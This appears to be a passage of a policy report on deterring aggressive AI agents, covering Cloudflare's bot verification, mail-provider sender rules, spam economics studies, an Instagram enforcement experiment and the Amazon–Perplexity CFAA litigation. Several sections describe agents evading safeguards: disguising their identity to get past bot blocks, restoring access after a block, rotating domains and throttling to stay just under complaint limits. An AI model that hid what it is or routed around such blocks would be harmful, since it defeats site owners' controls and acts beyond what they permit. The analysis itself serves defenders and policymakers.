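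There are two kinds of false positive. An operator with thousands of users may lose its status because of a few of them. A restrained newcomer that hasn't applied for verification is blocked by default, much as newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model start at a disadvantage because of what others have done. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports that Cloudflare's directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, but a hobbyist running an agent may never apply.

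An agent that Cloudflare shut out completely could no longer reach a fifth of the web's domains. But an operator that loses its verified status can stop signing its requests and disguise its agent. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, 13 of 16 agent set-ups got past Cloudflare's free blocking. If a disguised agent got through at the same rate on all of Cloudflare's sites, it would lose access to less than 4 per cent of the web's domains. That estimate is probably too low, because Cloudflare's paid detection may well catch more. Even a small loss of access could also be serious for an agent that has to use one particular shop, because there may be no substitute for it.

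Operators differ most in how easily they can replace their identity. OpenAI can't abandon its name, and a public record of misconduct would follow it to sites outside Cloudflare's network. Its agents also deal with the same sites every day, so a lasting ban would lose it a lot of future business. An unknown developer can buy a new domain for a few dollars, create new keys and apply again. The deterrent should work well on large operators with a reputation to protect. It has much less effect on operators that never applied for verified status, and aggressive operators have little reason to apply.

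### When honesty gets an agent blocked

Blocking a category of agents tends to stop only those that identify themselves as belonging to it. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) sent requests to thousands of news and misinformation sites under the names of various AI crawlers. They found that many sites refused the requests based purely on the declared name. Of the reputable news sites, 16.9 per cent blocked two names used for Anthropic's crawlers, but the same software could have avoided those blocks by identifying itself as Chrome. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free controls, the one agent that failed was probably the one that identified itself.

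Let h be the share of the sites a restrained agent needs that admit declared agents, and s the share where an undeclared agent gets through. If the errand is worth 6 units at each site that lets the agent in and nothing at each site that blocks it, the agent earns an average of 6h units per site by declaring itself and 6s by hiding. It does better by declaring itself only if h is greater than s. In the test of Cloudflare's free tools, s was 13 in 16, so more than 81 per cent of sites would have to admit declared agents for declaring to be the better choice.

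Honesty is the better choice on sites without advertising that follow Cloudflare's recommended settings, where h is 1, but an honest agent gets nothing on pages with advertisements, where h is 0. An agent could sign its requests to shops and hide its identity from newspapers, although Cloudflare might link the two through fingerprinting and withdraw the operator's status. The rule for pages with advertisements therefore puts the most pressure on operators that want to stay honest.

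Cloudflare managers Lee and Becker acknowledge that the advantage of established search companies gives new competitors an incentive to be evasive. They say honest operators should get more access, and Cloudflare recommends that most sites allow verified bots and agents. In November 2026, Becker said that if well-behaved agents did not get more access, users would switch to one that "just doesn't follow the rules".

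This reply is sound in principle, because raising h has the same effect as raising the reward for restraint. But Cloudflare's default for pages with advertisements works against it, and better disguise would too, because it raises s. Better detection helps only if sites use it against undeclared agents and let declared ones in. If a site uses detection to enforce a ban on both, the restrained agent gains nothing from either choice.

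### One bad user behind a shared agent

Verified status belongs to an operator, but thousands of people may use the same agent. Cloudflare illustrates the problem with Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through Ezra, its only option is to ban her, which also locks out the other three clients.

Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published on 4 November, introduced controls for personal agents that run on an operator's computers. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) gives Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples. Site owners can see how many requests each agent sends and which pages it visits. They can allow the agent, block it entirely or block it only on pages with advertisements. They can also act against a single user using a hashed user ID, a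 code that identifies one account without showing the person's name.

The hashed ID makes a penalty more effective as well as fairer. In the earlier example of a hundred principals who shared the loss from a ban, restraint was the better choice only when the detection rate was above about 40 per cent. If the site can ban the aggressive principal's own account, worth 20 units to him, a rate of about 15 per cent is enough.

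The feature is still in early access. It applies to login and sign-up requests, so it can't single out a user whose agent copies public pages without an account. A banned user may also open another account.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, a company that issues digital proof that someone is a unique person, have proposed a more general scheme with four levels of identification. At the first level, the site knows only which agent is visiting. At the second, it can link the requests within one session and end that session without affecting other users. At the third, it can link a user's sessions through a stable account identifier. The fourth level would be reserved for high-risk actions and would use an identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID.

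The operator must also act when a site reports an abusive user, so that the site need not block all of the operator's users. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls for Verified status but has given no date. An operator that ignored reports would then risk losing access to all of Cloudflare's customers, which would give it a reason to restrain users even when their misconduct does not harm it directly.

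### What blocking costs others

A site that blocks a search crawler loses visitors, and one that blocks an agent may lose a customer. Lee and Becker point out that the problem for small sites, unlike large publishers, is often that nobody can find them. Preventing an AI assistant from recommending such a site could do more harm than the server load the block avoids. A newspaper may still decide to block agents, since a user who reads an agent's summary of an article doesn't see the advertisements.

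Blocking also affects what well-behaved crawlers can read. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites with those of 493 misinformation sites. They found that 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites listed an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and misinformation sites fewer than one. The gap has grown quickly, as only 23 per cent of reputable sites had such a ban in September 2023.

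A crawler that obeys these files will therefore find misinformation more accessible than reputable news. The study doesn't measure whether this makes models or their answers less accurate, and a company can buy a licence for articles that its crawler isn't allowed to take. But a small operator that follows the rules without such licences gets fewer pages and a worse selection of sources, which can lower the quality of what its agent delivers. An aggressive competitor can read both kinds of site.

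### One gatekeeper

Cloudflare defines the classes of bot, decides which bots are Verified and which operators are Accountable, and enforces these decisions across its network. It also runs the payment scheme and sells a cloud browser for agents, and one of its own bots, URL Scanner, has Verified status. An operator that believes it lost its status unjustly must therefore appeal to a company that may also be its rival, though this doesn't prove that Cloudflare treats competitors unfairly.

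Open standards would reduce this dependence. Any site can check a Web Bot Auth signature itself, and Cloudflare is taking its proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. But a signature only identifies the visitor. A site that doesn't want to assess hundreds of operators will still rely on someone else's list of trusted ones, and Cloudflare's list comes with the service many sites already use.

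Privacy limits how far identification can go. Lee and Becker concede that their system might not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". An identifier that stays the same across sites would make bans hard to escape, but it could also let sites connect a person's visits to a clinic, a bank and a political forum. Tools for Humanity, which helped to design the four levels, sells a credential of this type. Cloudflare is working on a protocol called MOLE, which would let a site cap each visitor's requests without learning who the user is. The site would then have no identity to ban if a visitor misused what it got.

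## Spam filters and sender reputation

A mail provider can learn from recipients whether they wanted a message, whereas a website's bot detector must infer a visitor's intentions from technical traits. Each click on "report spam" shows that somebody found a message unwelcome, whether a person or a program wrote it. Spam filters therefore come closer than bot detection to penalizing aggression itself. Over their long history, spam remained profitable even though the best filters stopped nearly all of it.

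### From the sending domain to the inbox

A mail provider first checks which domain a message comes from, using three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending machine's address is on it. With DKIM, the sender's server adds a cryptographic signature to the message, much as Web Bot Auth does for a web request.

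SPF and DKIM don't by themselves verify the From line that the reader sees. SPF checks a separate return address that only the servers use, so a fraudster could pass it with his own domain and still show a bank's domain in the From line. DMARC requires the domain in the From line to match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner publish an instruction for mail that fails, such as rejecting it.

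An aggressive agent with its own domain can pass all three email authentication checks (SPF, DKIM and DMARC). The checks deter abuse mainly by tying each message to a domain that outsiders can't easily forge, so complaints count against the right sender.

The provider also uses a classifier, which compares a message's wording, links and formatting with those of earlier spam and wanted mail and combines the clues into a score. Senders can respond by varying the text.

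A sender's reputation depends on how its earlier messages fared. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, spam reports lower a domain's reputation over time, and frequent reports make its later messages more likely to go to the spam folder. Gmail also limits how much mail each domain and IP address can deliver in a given time. A sender that suddenly doubles its volume may hit the limit or lose reputation. Yahoo's *FAQs* list the reputations of the IP address, the domain, the links and the sender's network among the factors it considers. Yahoo usually sends mail to the spam folder only when a poor reputation coincides with another problem, such as many complaints or disguised links.

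Each of these checks can penalise legitimate senders. Google warns that senders who share an IP address also share its reputation. Forwarding can make a genuine message fail SPF, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list. A reader commenting on Microsoft's 2025 post *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, which announced stricter checks, described buying event tickets with a forwarded address and never receiving the email needed to open the ticket app. The reader suspected that Outlook.com had rejected it. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens.

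### The rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo introduced stricter requirements for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. The table combines information from Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations*, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* and the providers' other help pages.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
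| Recipients covered | Personal Gmail accounts | Yahoo's consumer mail, including AOL | Outlook.com, Hotmail, Live and MSN |
| Who is a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours | "A significant volume", with no figure | About 5,000 messages or more a day |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% or more | Below 0.3% | No published figure |
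| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | One click, honoured within 48 hours | One click, honoured within 2 days | Easy to find and use |

Google counts all mail from the same primary domain together, so a sender can't use subdomains to stay below the bulk-sender threshold of 5,000. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Yahoo calculates the complaint rate only from mail that reached the inbox, so a sender can't lower its rate by sending mail that goes to spam folders. If a sender mails 20,000 people, half the messages go to spam folders and 40 people complain, the rate is 0.4 per cent rather than 0.2.

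Enforcement has become stricter in stages. Google first returned temporary errors for mail that failed its requirements, began rejecting some of that mail in April 2024, and announced more temporary and permanent rejections from November 2025. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the requirements did not change. Microsoft's policy page still describes the junk folder as the first step and rejection as a possible second. However, Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes a later decision to reject failing mail, and BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reports that rejections began on 5 May 2025.

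The harshest penalties apply to technical faults. Google may reject a message that fails authentication, but the formal penalty for a complaint rate above 0.3 per cent is losing access to help with delivery problems. The sender can regain access after seven consecutive days below that level. Complaints also make it harder to reach the inbox. Google says this effect is gradual, starting above 0.1 per cent and growing stronger from 0.3 per cent, but doesn't publish how much mail a sender loses at each level.

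Microsoft has rules against persistence too. A sender must not resend a message to a recipient after a permanent rejection, and must stop writing to that recipient after several rejections. Microsoft also forbids probing its servers to find out which addresses exist.

These rules leave out much of the mail that sales agents send. Google's requirements don't apply to messages received by Google Workspace accounts, which businesses use, and Microsoft's cover only its consumer services. Email to a dental practice with its own domain falls outside both sets of rules, although the practice's provider may still filter spam. GMass, a company that sells software for unsolicited sales email, passed on the view that Google's changes were unlikely to have much effect on people who send such email. GMass has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the exemptions make it plausible.

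### 180 replies against 72

Suppose an aggressive agent mails 20,000 people and 1 per cent of those who receive the message in their inbox reply. A restrained agent picks 2,000 people more carefully and gets a reply rate of 4 per cent. If 90 per cent of each agent's mail reaches the inbox, the aggressive agent gets 180 replies and the restrained one 72. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

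If every message reached the inbox, the aggressive agent would get 200 replies. If a filter blocked half of its messages, it would still get 100. It falls behind only if less than 36 per cent of its mail gets through. The example counts all replies equally, although some may be angry refusals.

Complaint thresholds are rates, so they don't directly penalize the larger mailing. The aggressive agent has 18,000 messages in inboxes and reaches 0.3 per cent with 54 complaints, while the restrained agent has 1,800 and exceeds that level with six. The aggressive agent can therefore annoy ten times as many people under the same rule. It does worse only if its less relevant messages draw complaints from a larger share of recipients.

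In a small mailing, a single complaint can also change the complaint rate sharply. If one of the sixty dentists in the report's opening example clicked "report spam", the restrained agent's rate would be 1.7 per cent. Google and Yahoo advise senders to write only to people who have signed up, so even the restrained agent's letters go against their recommendations.

The aggressive agent could also easily stay below the bulk threshold by sending its 20,000 messages over ten days, 2,000 a day. It would still have to meet Google's basic requirements, including the 0.3 per cent limit on complaints, but it would not need DMARC or one-click unsubscribing.

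A damaged reputation lasts beyond one mailing. Suppose complaints about the first campaign reduce the share of the aggressive agent's mail that reaches the inbox from 90 to 20 per cent, while the restrained agent stays at 90. Each later campaign brings the aggressive agent 40 replies and the restrained one 72. After four campaigns the aggressive agent is still slightly ahead, with 300 total replies against 288, but after five it is behind, with 340 against 360. A principal who plans only one or two campaigns would still choose the aggressive agent.

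If the company sends its invoices and appointment reminders from the same domain as its sales mail, they may land in spam folders too. This loss is L in the payoff model, and for an established business it could easily outweigh the extra replies. A company can avoid most of it by sending its sales mail from a separate domain.

The aggressive agent can also replace that domain after every campaign. If 90 per cent of the mail from each new domain reaches the inbox, the agent gets 180 replies per campaign. Mail providers make this harder by distrusting new domains. Google advises senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly, and it enforces its bulk rules on a faster timetable for new domains.

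Suppose a new domain can send only 500 messages before its mail stops getting through. The agent then needs 40 domains to reach 20,000 people. At $10 each, they cost $400 and bring in 108 more replies than the restrained agent, or about $3.70 per extra reply. If one reply in ten leads to a $500 sale, a reply is worth $50, and the strategy stays profitable until domains cost about $135 each. The provider could also make it unprofitable by lowering the allowance to about 37 messages per domain, but then an honest new business could hardly use email.

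### One order in twelve million messages

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known measurement of how much spam earns. The researchers studied Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). Storm's ordinary machines sent the spam and received their instructions through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries in their laboratory and changed the links in the instructions that passed through, so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website where visits could be counted.

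One campaign advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the receiving server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

Kanich and colleagues counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale, although the copied site took no money. On that basis, the Storm botnet made one sale for every 12.4 million messages.

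The 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5 per cent of Storm's activity, so the whole botnet might have sold $7,000 of goods a day, and about $3.5 million a year if it had kept up its busiest rate. They warn that these figures rest on very few sales and that nobody should apply the conversion rates to other campaigns.

Spammers who advertised for a pharmacy typically kept about half of each sale. At that share, the Storm botnet earned about $4 per million messages. Hiring someone to send them would have cost a little under $80, so the campaign could be profitable only for someone who could send spam far more cheaply. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the botnet's operators were probably running the campaign themselves. They also suggested that the profit margin might be thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

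The large providers' filters were already very effective against this campaign. The researchers had Storm send the same spam to test accounts. About one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail.

Other addresses had much weaker protection. If every provider had matched Gmail, only about 24,000 of the campaign's messages would have reached inboxes, and nearly half of them would have had to lead to a visit to account for the 10,522 visits. Some people may have clicked on messages in their spam folders, but many of the visits probably came through weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues found many smaller domains that seemed to have no effective filtering, and together these made up a considerable share of the addresses.

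Blocklists of IP addresses also caught Storm's machines quickly. Of the machines that reported on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on a widely used blocklist at some point. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Mail servers that used such lists then rejected much more of the machines' spam. But the botnet could use other hijacked machines, so losing one had little effect on its operators.

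A high detection rate was therefore not enough to make restraint more profitable than sending more spam. Each message cost almost nothing to send and was very unlikely to produce a sale, so the spammer lost little when one was filtered. If a filter let through only a tenth as much spam as before, the spammer could send ten times as much. Kanich and colleagues write that content filters did push spammers to send more, and they cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day. Filters protected individual inboxes, but the extra volume burdened the network and anyone with a weaker filter.

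### Three banks

If a sender can replace its machines and domains cheaply, a defence may work better if it targets something the sender can't replace. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for such a weak point. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They also placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks received the money.

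Domains and servers were poor targets for defenders because they were cheap to replace. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains, but spammers could switch to another registrar and buy domains in bulk for less than $1 each. A thousand hijacked computers cost between $5 and $200, depending on the region.

Banks were much harder to replace. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases for which the researchers obtained payment details. When they weighted the shops by the amount of spam advertising them, three banks served over 95 per cent of the trade. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and the researchers found no provider that would do it in less than five days. They continued to place orders for another four months, during which many shops changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

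Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to blacklisted banks. Investigators could add a bank to the blacklist after a few test purchases, faster than a shop could open a new account. The researchers cited American restrictions on card payments for online gambling as a precedent, but expected political resistance. Payment is a promising target, but the study did not test whether cutting it off would reduce spam.

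The proposal could still work where filters had not, because a shop that loses its bank can't take payment from any customer until it finds another. In the payoff model, losing the bank means both a large L and a high identity cost.

The proposal fits criminal shops better than an ordinary company whose sales agent sends too much email. Few people would want a bank to cut off a dental software company for that. But such a company relies on other services that are hard to replace, and their providers could act instead. Google tells companies that send email for others to immediately remove any client who sends spam, and LinkedIn has acted against an AI outreach firm.

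### When a language model writes the letters

Storm's machines filled in templates with random words, names and subject lines so that no two messages were identical. A language model can do this much better, because it can write a new letter for each recipient based on that person's website. A classifier that looks for repeated wording then finds less of it. Authentication, volume limits and complaints work as before, because none of them depends on who wrote the text.

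Better letters could also make recipients more willing to reply. If personal details raised the aggressive agent's reply rate from 1 to 2 per cent, it would need only 18 per cent of its mail to get through, instead of 36 per cent, to match the restrained agent's replies. It might also draw fewer complaints, because people may be slower to report a letter that seems meant for them. If the restrained agent used the same model, its reply rate might rise too, and the threshold could return to 36 per cent.

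Principals can't be sure what reply rates to expect. Outreach companies have an interest in publishing high figures, and even figures for how many people open a message are doubtful. Google doesn't track opens and says it can't verify the open rates that third parties report.

The cost of writing each letter individually limits which spam campaigns can use the method. If the model costs a tenth of a cent per letter, a million letters cost $1,000. Storm earned about $4 per million messages, so it would have lost money on AI-written letters. For the dental software, the same price adds only $20 to a campaign of 20,000 letters, less than the value of a single reply. Individually written letters are therefore more likely in business sales, where a customer is worth hundreds of dollars, than in mass advertising for cheap goods. As models become cheaper, such letters will become profitable for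 less valuable sales too.

Business sales also have a smaller audience. Storm could email almost anyone with an address, but an agent selling to dentists will run out of practices to contact. If filters stop half of its mail, it can't easily make up the lost replies by finding twice as many practices, so it has to email the same ones again, which is likely to draw more complaints.

Agents could also learn to stay just within the limits. Google's error messages identify the requirement that a sender failed, and its Postmaster Tools show bulk senders their complaint rate each day. An agent could use this feedback to slow down whenever its rate approached 0.1 per cent, rather like the rational seller in the simulation by Yang and colleagues, who lied only as much as the platform tolerated. With 18,000 messages in inboxes, it could draw up to 18 complaints without exceeding that rate. Many more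 recipients might find the letter annoying but delete it without complaining, and the complaint rate would not count them.

An honest company can use the same feedback to correct a mistake in its mailing list, so hiding it would hurt restrained senders too. A provider could instead give more weight to other signs that people don't want the mail. Google already suggests that senders consider unsubscribing recipients who don't open or read their mail, and Yahoo warns that mailing people who don't read the messages harms the sender's reputation. Such a penalty would affect the agent that writes to 20,000 people and interests only 200 of them, even if hardly anyone complains.

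## Platform bans, terms of service and the courts

A marketplace or social network can exclude an agent altogether, whereas a mail provider judges a sender message by message. Nobody can buy, post or send messages on these platforms without an account, and everyone who opens one accepts the platform's terms. A ban can do far more harm than an undelivered email. However, the harm often falls on the principal, who may know little about how the agent behaves, and platforms also exclude agents for reasons other than aggression.

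### From a clause to a lawsuit

Exclusion usually begins with the terms of service. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Amazon's rules on agents apply to the customers who use agents, not the companies that make them. If an agent hides what it is, the customer has broken the contract, perhaps without knowing it. eBay also added a clause on buying agents to its user agreement in 2026. Without enforcement, such clauses work much like robots.txt and disadvantage only the principals who obey them.

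The platform may then warn the operator. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can shop for its users, and Amazon asked to be removed from the service. Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Ignoring a warning has no immediate consequences for the operator, but the platform can later tell a court that the operator knew its agent was unwelcome.

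A technical block often comes next. On the evening of 20 September, people who sent Meta's Muse agent to Amazon began to see a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. They could still shop there themselves, but the block removed part of what Meta's product could do.

Suspending an account is much harsher on the principal, who loses its history, contacts and reviews. Notebookcheck reports that Camille Hanson taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram until March 2026, when Meta marked her accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception without telling her which post was at fault. She appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal a week later. Her case apparently didn't involve agents, but a principal whose agent triggers a ban by mistake might have as little chance to explain.

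The last step is a lawsuit, which usually targets the operator.

| Step | What the principal loses | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The agent's help, if the principal obeys | Customers who obey |
| Warning to the operator | Nothing | The chance to claim ignorance later |
| Technical block | The agent's help on that site | Part of its product |
| Account suspension | The account and everything attached to it | Perhaps a customer |
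| Lawsuit | Usually nothing, though a platform might sue users | Legal costs, damages or the right to continue |

A platform can skip steps or take them in a different order. Suspending a principal also hurts the platform, because it can no longer serve that customer. This may be why Amazon blocked the agent but left the shoppers' accounts open.

### Instagram's visible and hidden penalties

The best experiment on how automation services react to enforcement took place on Instagram in 2017. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) studied five companies that automate their customers' Instagram accounts. The research team included Facebook employees, so it could change how Instagram treated these accounts.

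Customers gave a service their password, and the service followed people or liked their photos in the customer's name. Three of the services relied on strangers to follow or like back. In tests by DeKoven and colleagues, 10 to 16 per cent of the follows these services sent led the other person to follow back. The other two services made their customers follow and like each other. The researchers estimated that three of the businesses together took more than $1 million a month.

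The experiment tested a conduct-based defence, since it penalized volume. The researchers identified the networks the services operated from and set a daily limit on each account's actions there. If ordinary people also used a network, they set the limit so that only the most active 1 per cent of them exceeded it, and they set a lower limit on networks that only the services used.

The researchers then divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. In one group, Instagram immediately blocked every follow or like above the limit. In another, it let the extra follows through but removed them a day later, which it could not do with likes. A third group had no limits, for comparison. This phase lasted six weeks.

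All the services in the trial reacted immediately to blocked follows. They reduced their activity to just below the limit and kept testing whether it had changed. The researchers think software made these adjustments, and the published code they found for one service detected blocks. Only Hublaagram, the service with the most customers, reacted to blocked likes, and it took about three weeks. None of the services reacted to the delayed removals.

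The services might have overlooked a penalty that affected so few customers, so in a second phase the researchers extended the measures to 90 per cent of accounts. They used delayed removal in the first week and blocking in the second. Boostgram, one of the services that relied on strangers to follow back, again ignored the removals and reduced its activity once the blocking started.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service sends 200 follows a day for a customer and Instagram's limit is 60. Instagram can block the other 140 immediately or remove them a day later, and either way 60 remain the next day. If Instagram blocks them, the service learns of the limit and can look for a network where it doesn't apply. If Instagram removes them later, the service has no obvious reason to move.

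Events after the experiment fit this explanation. Instagram continued to block likes and remove follows for several months. Every service eventually avoided the block by sending its likes through other networks, and one used a large set of intermediary machines to do so. Two related services moved their follows back to a network where Instagram was still removing them. But Hublaagram couldn't keep its actions unblocked for long and stopped accepting payments, so a visible penalty can badly damage a business that fails to evade it.

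DeKoven and colleagues conclude that delayed removal protects other users better in the long run, which is a strong argument for hiding a penalty if the aim is to limit harm. A hidden penalty is less useful if the aim is to make restraint the better strategy, because a service that doesn't notice the loss keeps sending 200 follows a day. Blocking did make the services cut back, but only down to the limit and only until they found a way around it.

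The services that relied on strangers may also have had little reason to care about the removals. A stranger who had already followed back would presumably remain a follower after Instagram removed the original follow. These services also offered to unfollow people automatically, so the removals partly did what the services already offered to do. This can't explain why Hublaagram ignored the removals, because it supplied the follows themselves.

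Few ordinary users complained to Instagram during the experiment, which is encouraging. But wrongly penalized users might not notice that a follow had disappeared a day later. Hidden penalties make false positives harder to discover and almost impossible to appeal.

The researchers did not test account bans. They considered blocking every customer's account undesirable, because customers also used their accounts legitimately. The services in 2017 ran on ordinary scripts. Hublaagram may have needed three weeks to write software that detected blocked likes. A company with current coding agents could probably do it much faster.

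### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading court case on AI agents and platform rules concerns Comet, a Perplexity web browser with an optional AI feature called the Assistant. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, when a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyse the images and send back instructions for the next step, which the user's browser carries out. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

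Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. According to Commit, a company blog, Amazon said in court filings that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that a Comet update restored access within 24 hours.

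In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, so its visits looked like those of a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product.

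On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a court order that applies until the case is decided. Jones Day (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access by Perplexity after Amazon sent a letter demanding that it stop. She reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the account holders had given theirs. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

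According to the law firm ZwillGen, Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a user's address, and Amazon answered that an address filler doesn't take instructions from a company's servers on how to move around a shop. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one judge at the June hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction.

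On 4 August, three judges cancelled the injunction, concluding that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to such agents.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The court read "whoever" as a person or an organization and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so someone else must have accessed Amazon's computers. The user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, but Perplexity's servers never did, so the court decided that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

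Judge Chesney had relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. The appeals court explained that the earlier case was mainly about authorization and had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers. Perplexity's case, however, depended on whether Perplexity had accessed anything at all.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's interpretation might have made people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court also thought the injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a young technology.

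The ruling is narrow. The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. It ruled only on the preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit continued.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's servers contradicted what the company had told the judges.

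Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. That claim could avoid the main obstacle in the August ruling, because employees are people and can access a website. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. These claims could succeed where the first ones failed if the Assistant works differently on those devices and Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly.

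### What platforms can still do

The ruling depends on where the agent's browser runs. The operator's computers communicate with the shop if the browser runs in the operator's data centre, but not if it runs on the user's laptop. The shop therefore has a better chance of winning a CFAA claim against an operator that uses its own data centre, even if both kinds of agent visit the same pages at the same speed and place the same order. For this reason, Ropes & Gray advises AI companies to think carefully about how they build their products.

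Meta's Muse could be more legally exposed than Perplexity's Comet. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine with its own browser. If a court regards that machine as Meta's, the reasoning that protected Perplexity may not protect Meta. Amazon has declined to comment on whether it will sue.

Platforms can still enforce their terms. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that its ruling doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms for users. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here a computer) as possible claims. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorized access under the CFAA, but the trial court later found that it had breached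 LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

That result doesn't transfer easily to Perplexity or Meta. hiQ had broken an agreement that applied to it, whereas Amazon's rules on agents apply to shoppers. Amazon could sue the shoppers, but a lawsuit over one $30 order would cost far more than it could recover. Its more practical option is to threaten to close their accounts. A shopper who loses an account because of an agent's conduct may get nothing from the agent's operator. The law firm Bristows warns that contracts for AI agents may leave customers with very little recourse against the supplier.

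In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with Ticketmaster's 2007 win against the software company RMG. He calls the facts murky, but as he reads them, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software that quickly bought scarce tickets, and relayed their requests through many IP addresses to make a block less likely. Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds even though the brokers ran the software. Goldman thinks courts may now examine how much an operator helps its users and hold it responsible beyond some point that nobody has yet defined. If that point depends on helping users evade blocks, the law would come closer to penalizing aggression than it does now.

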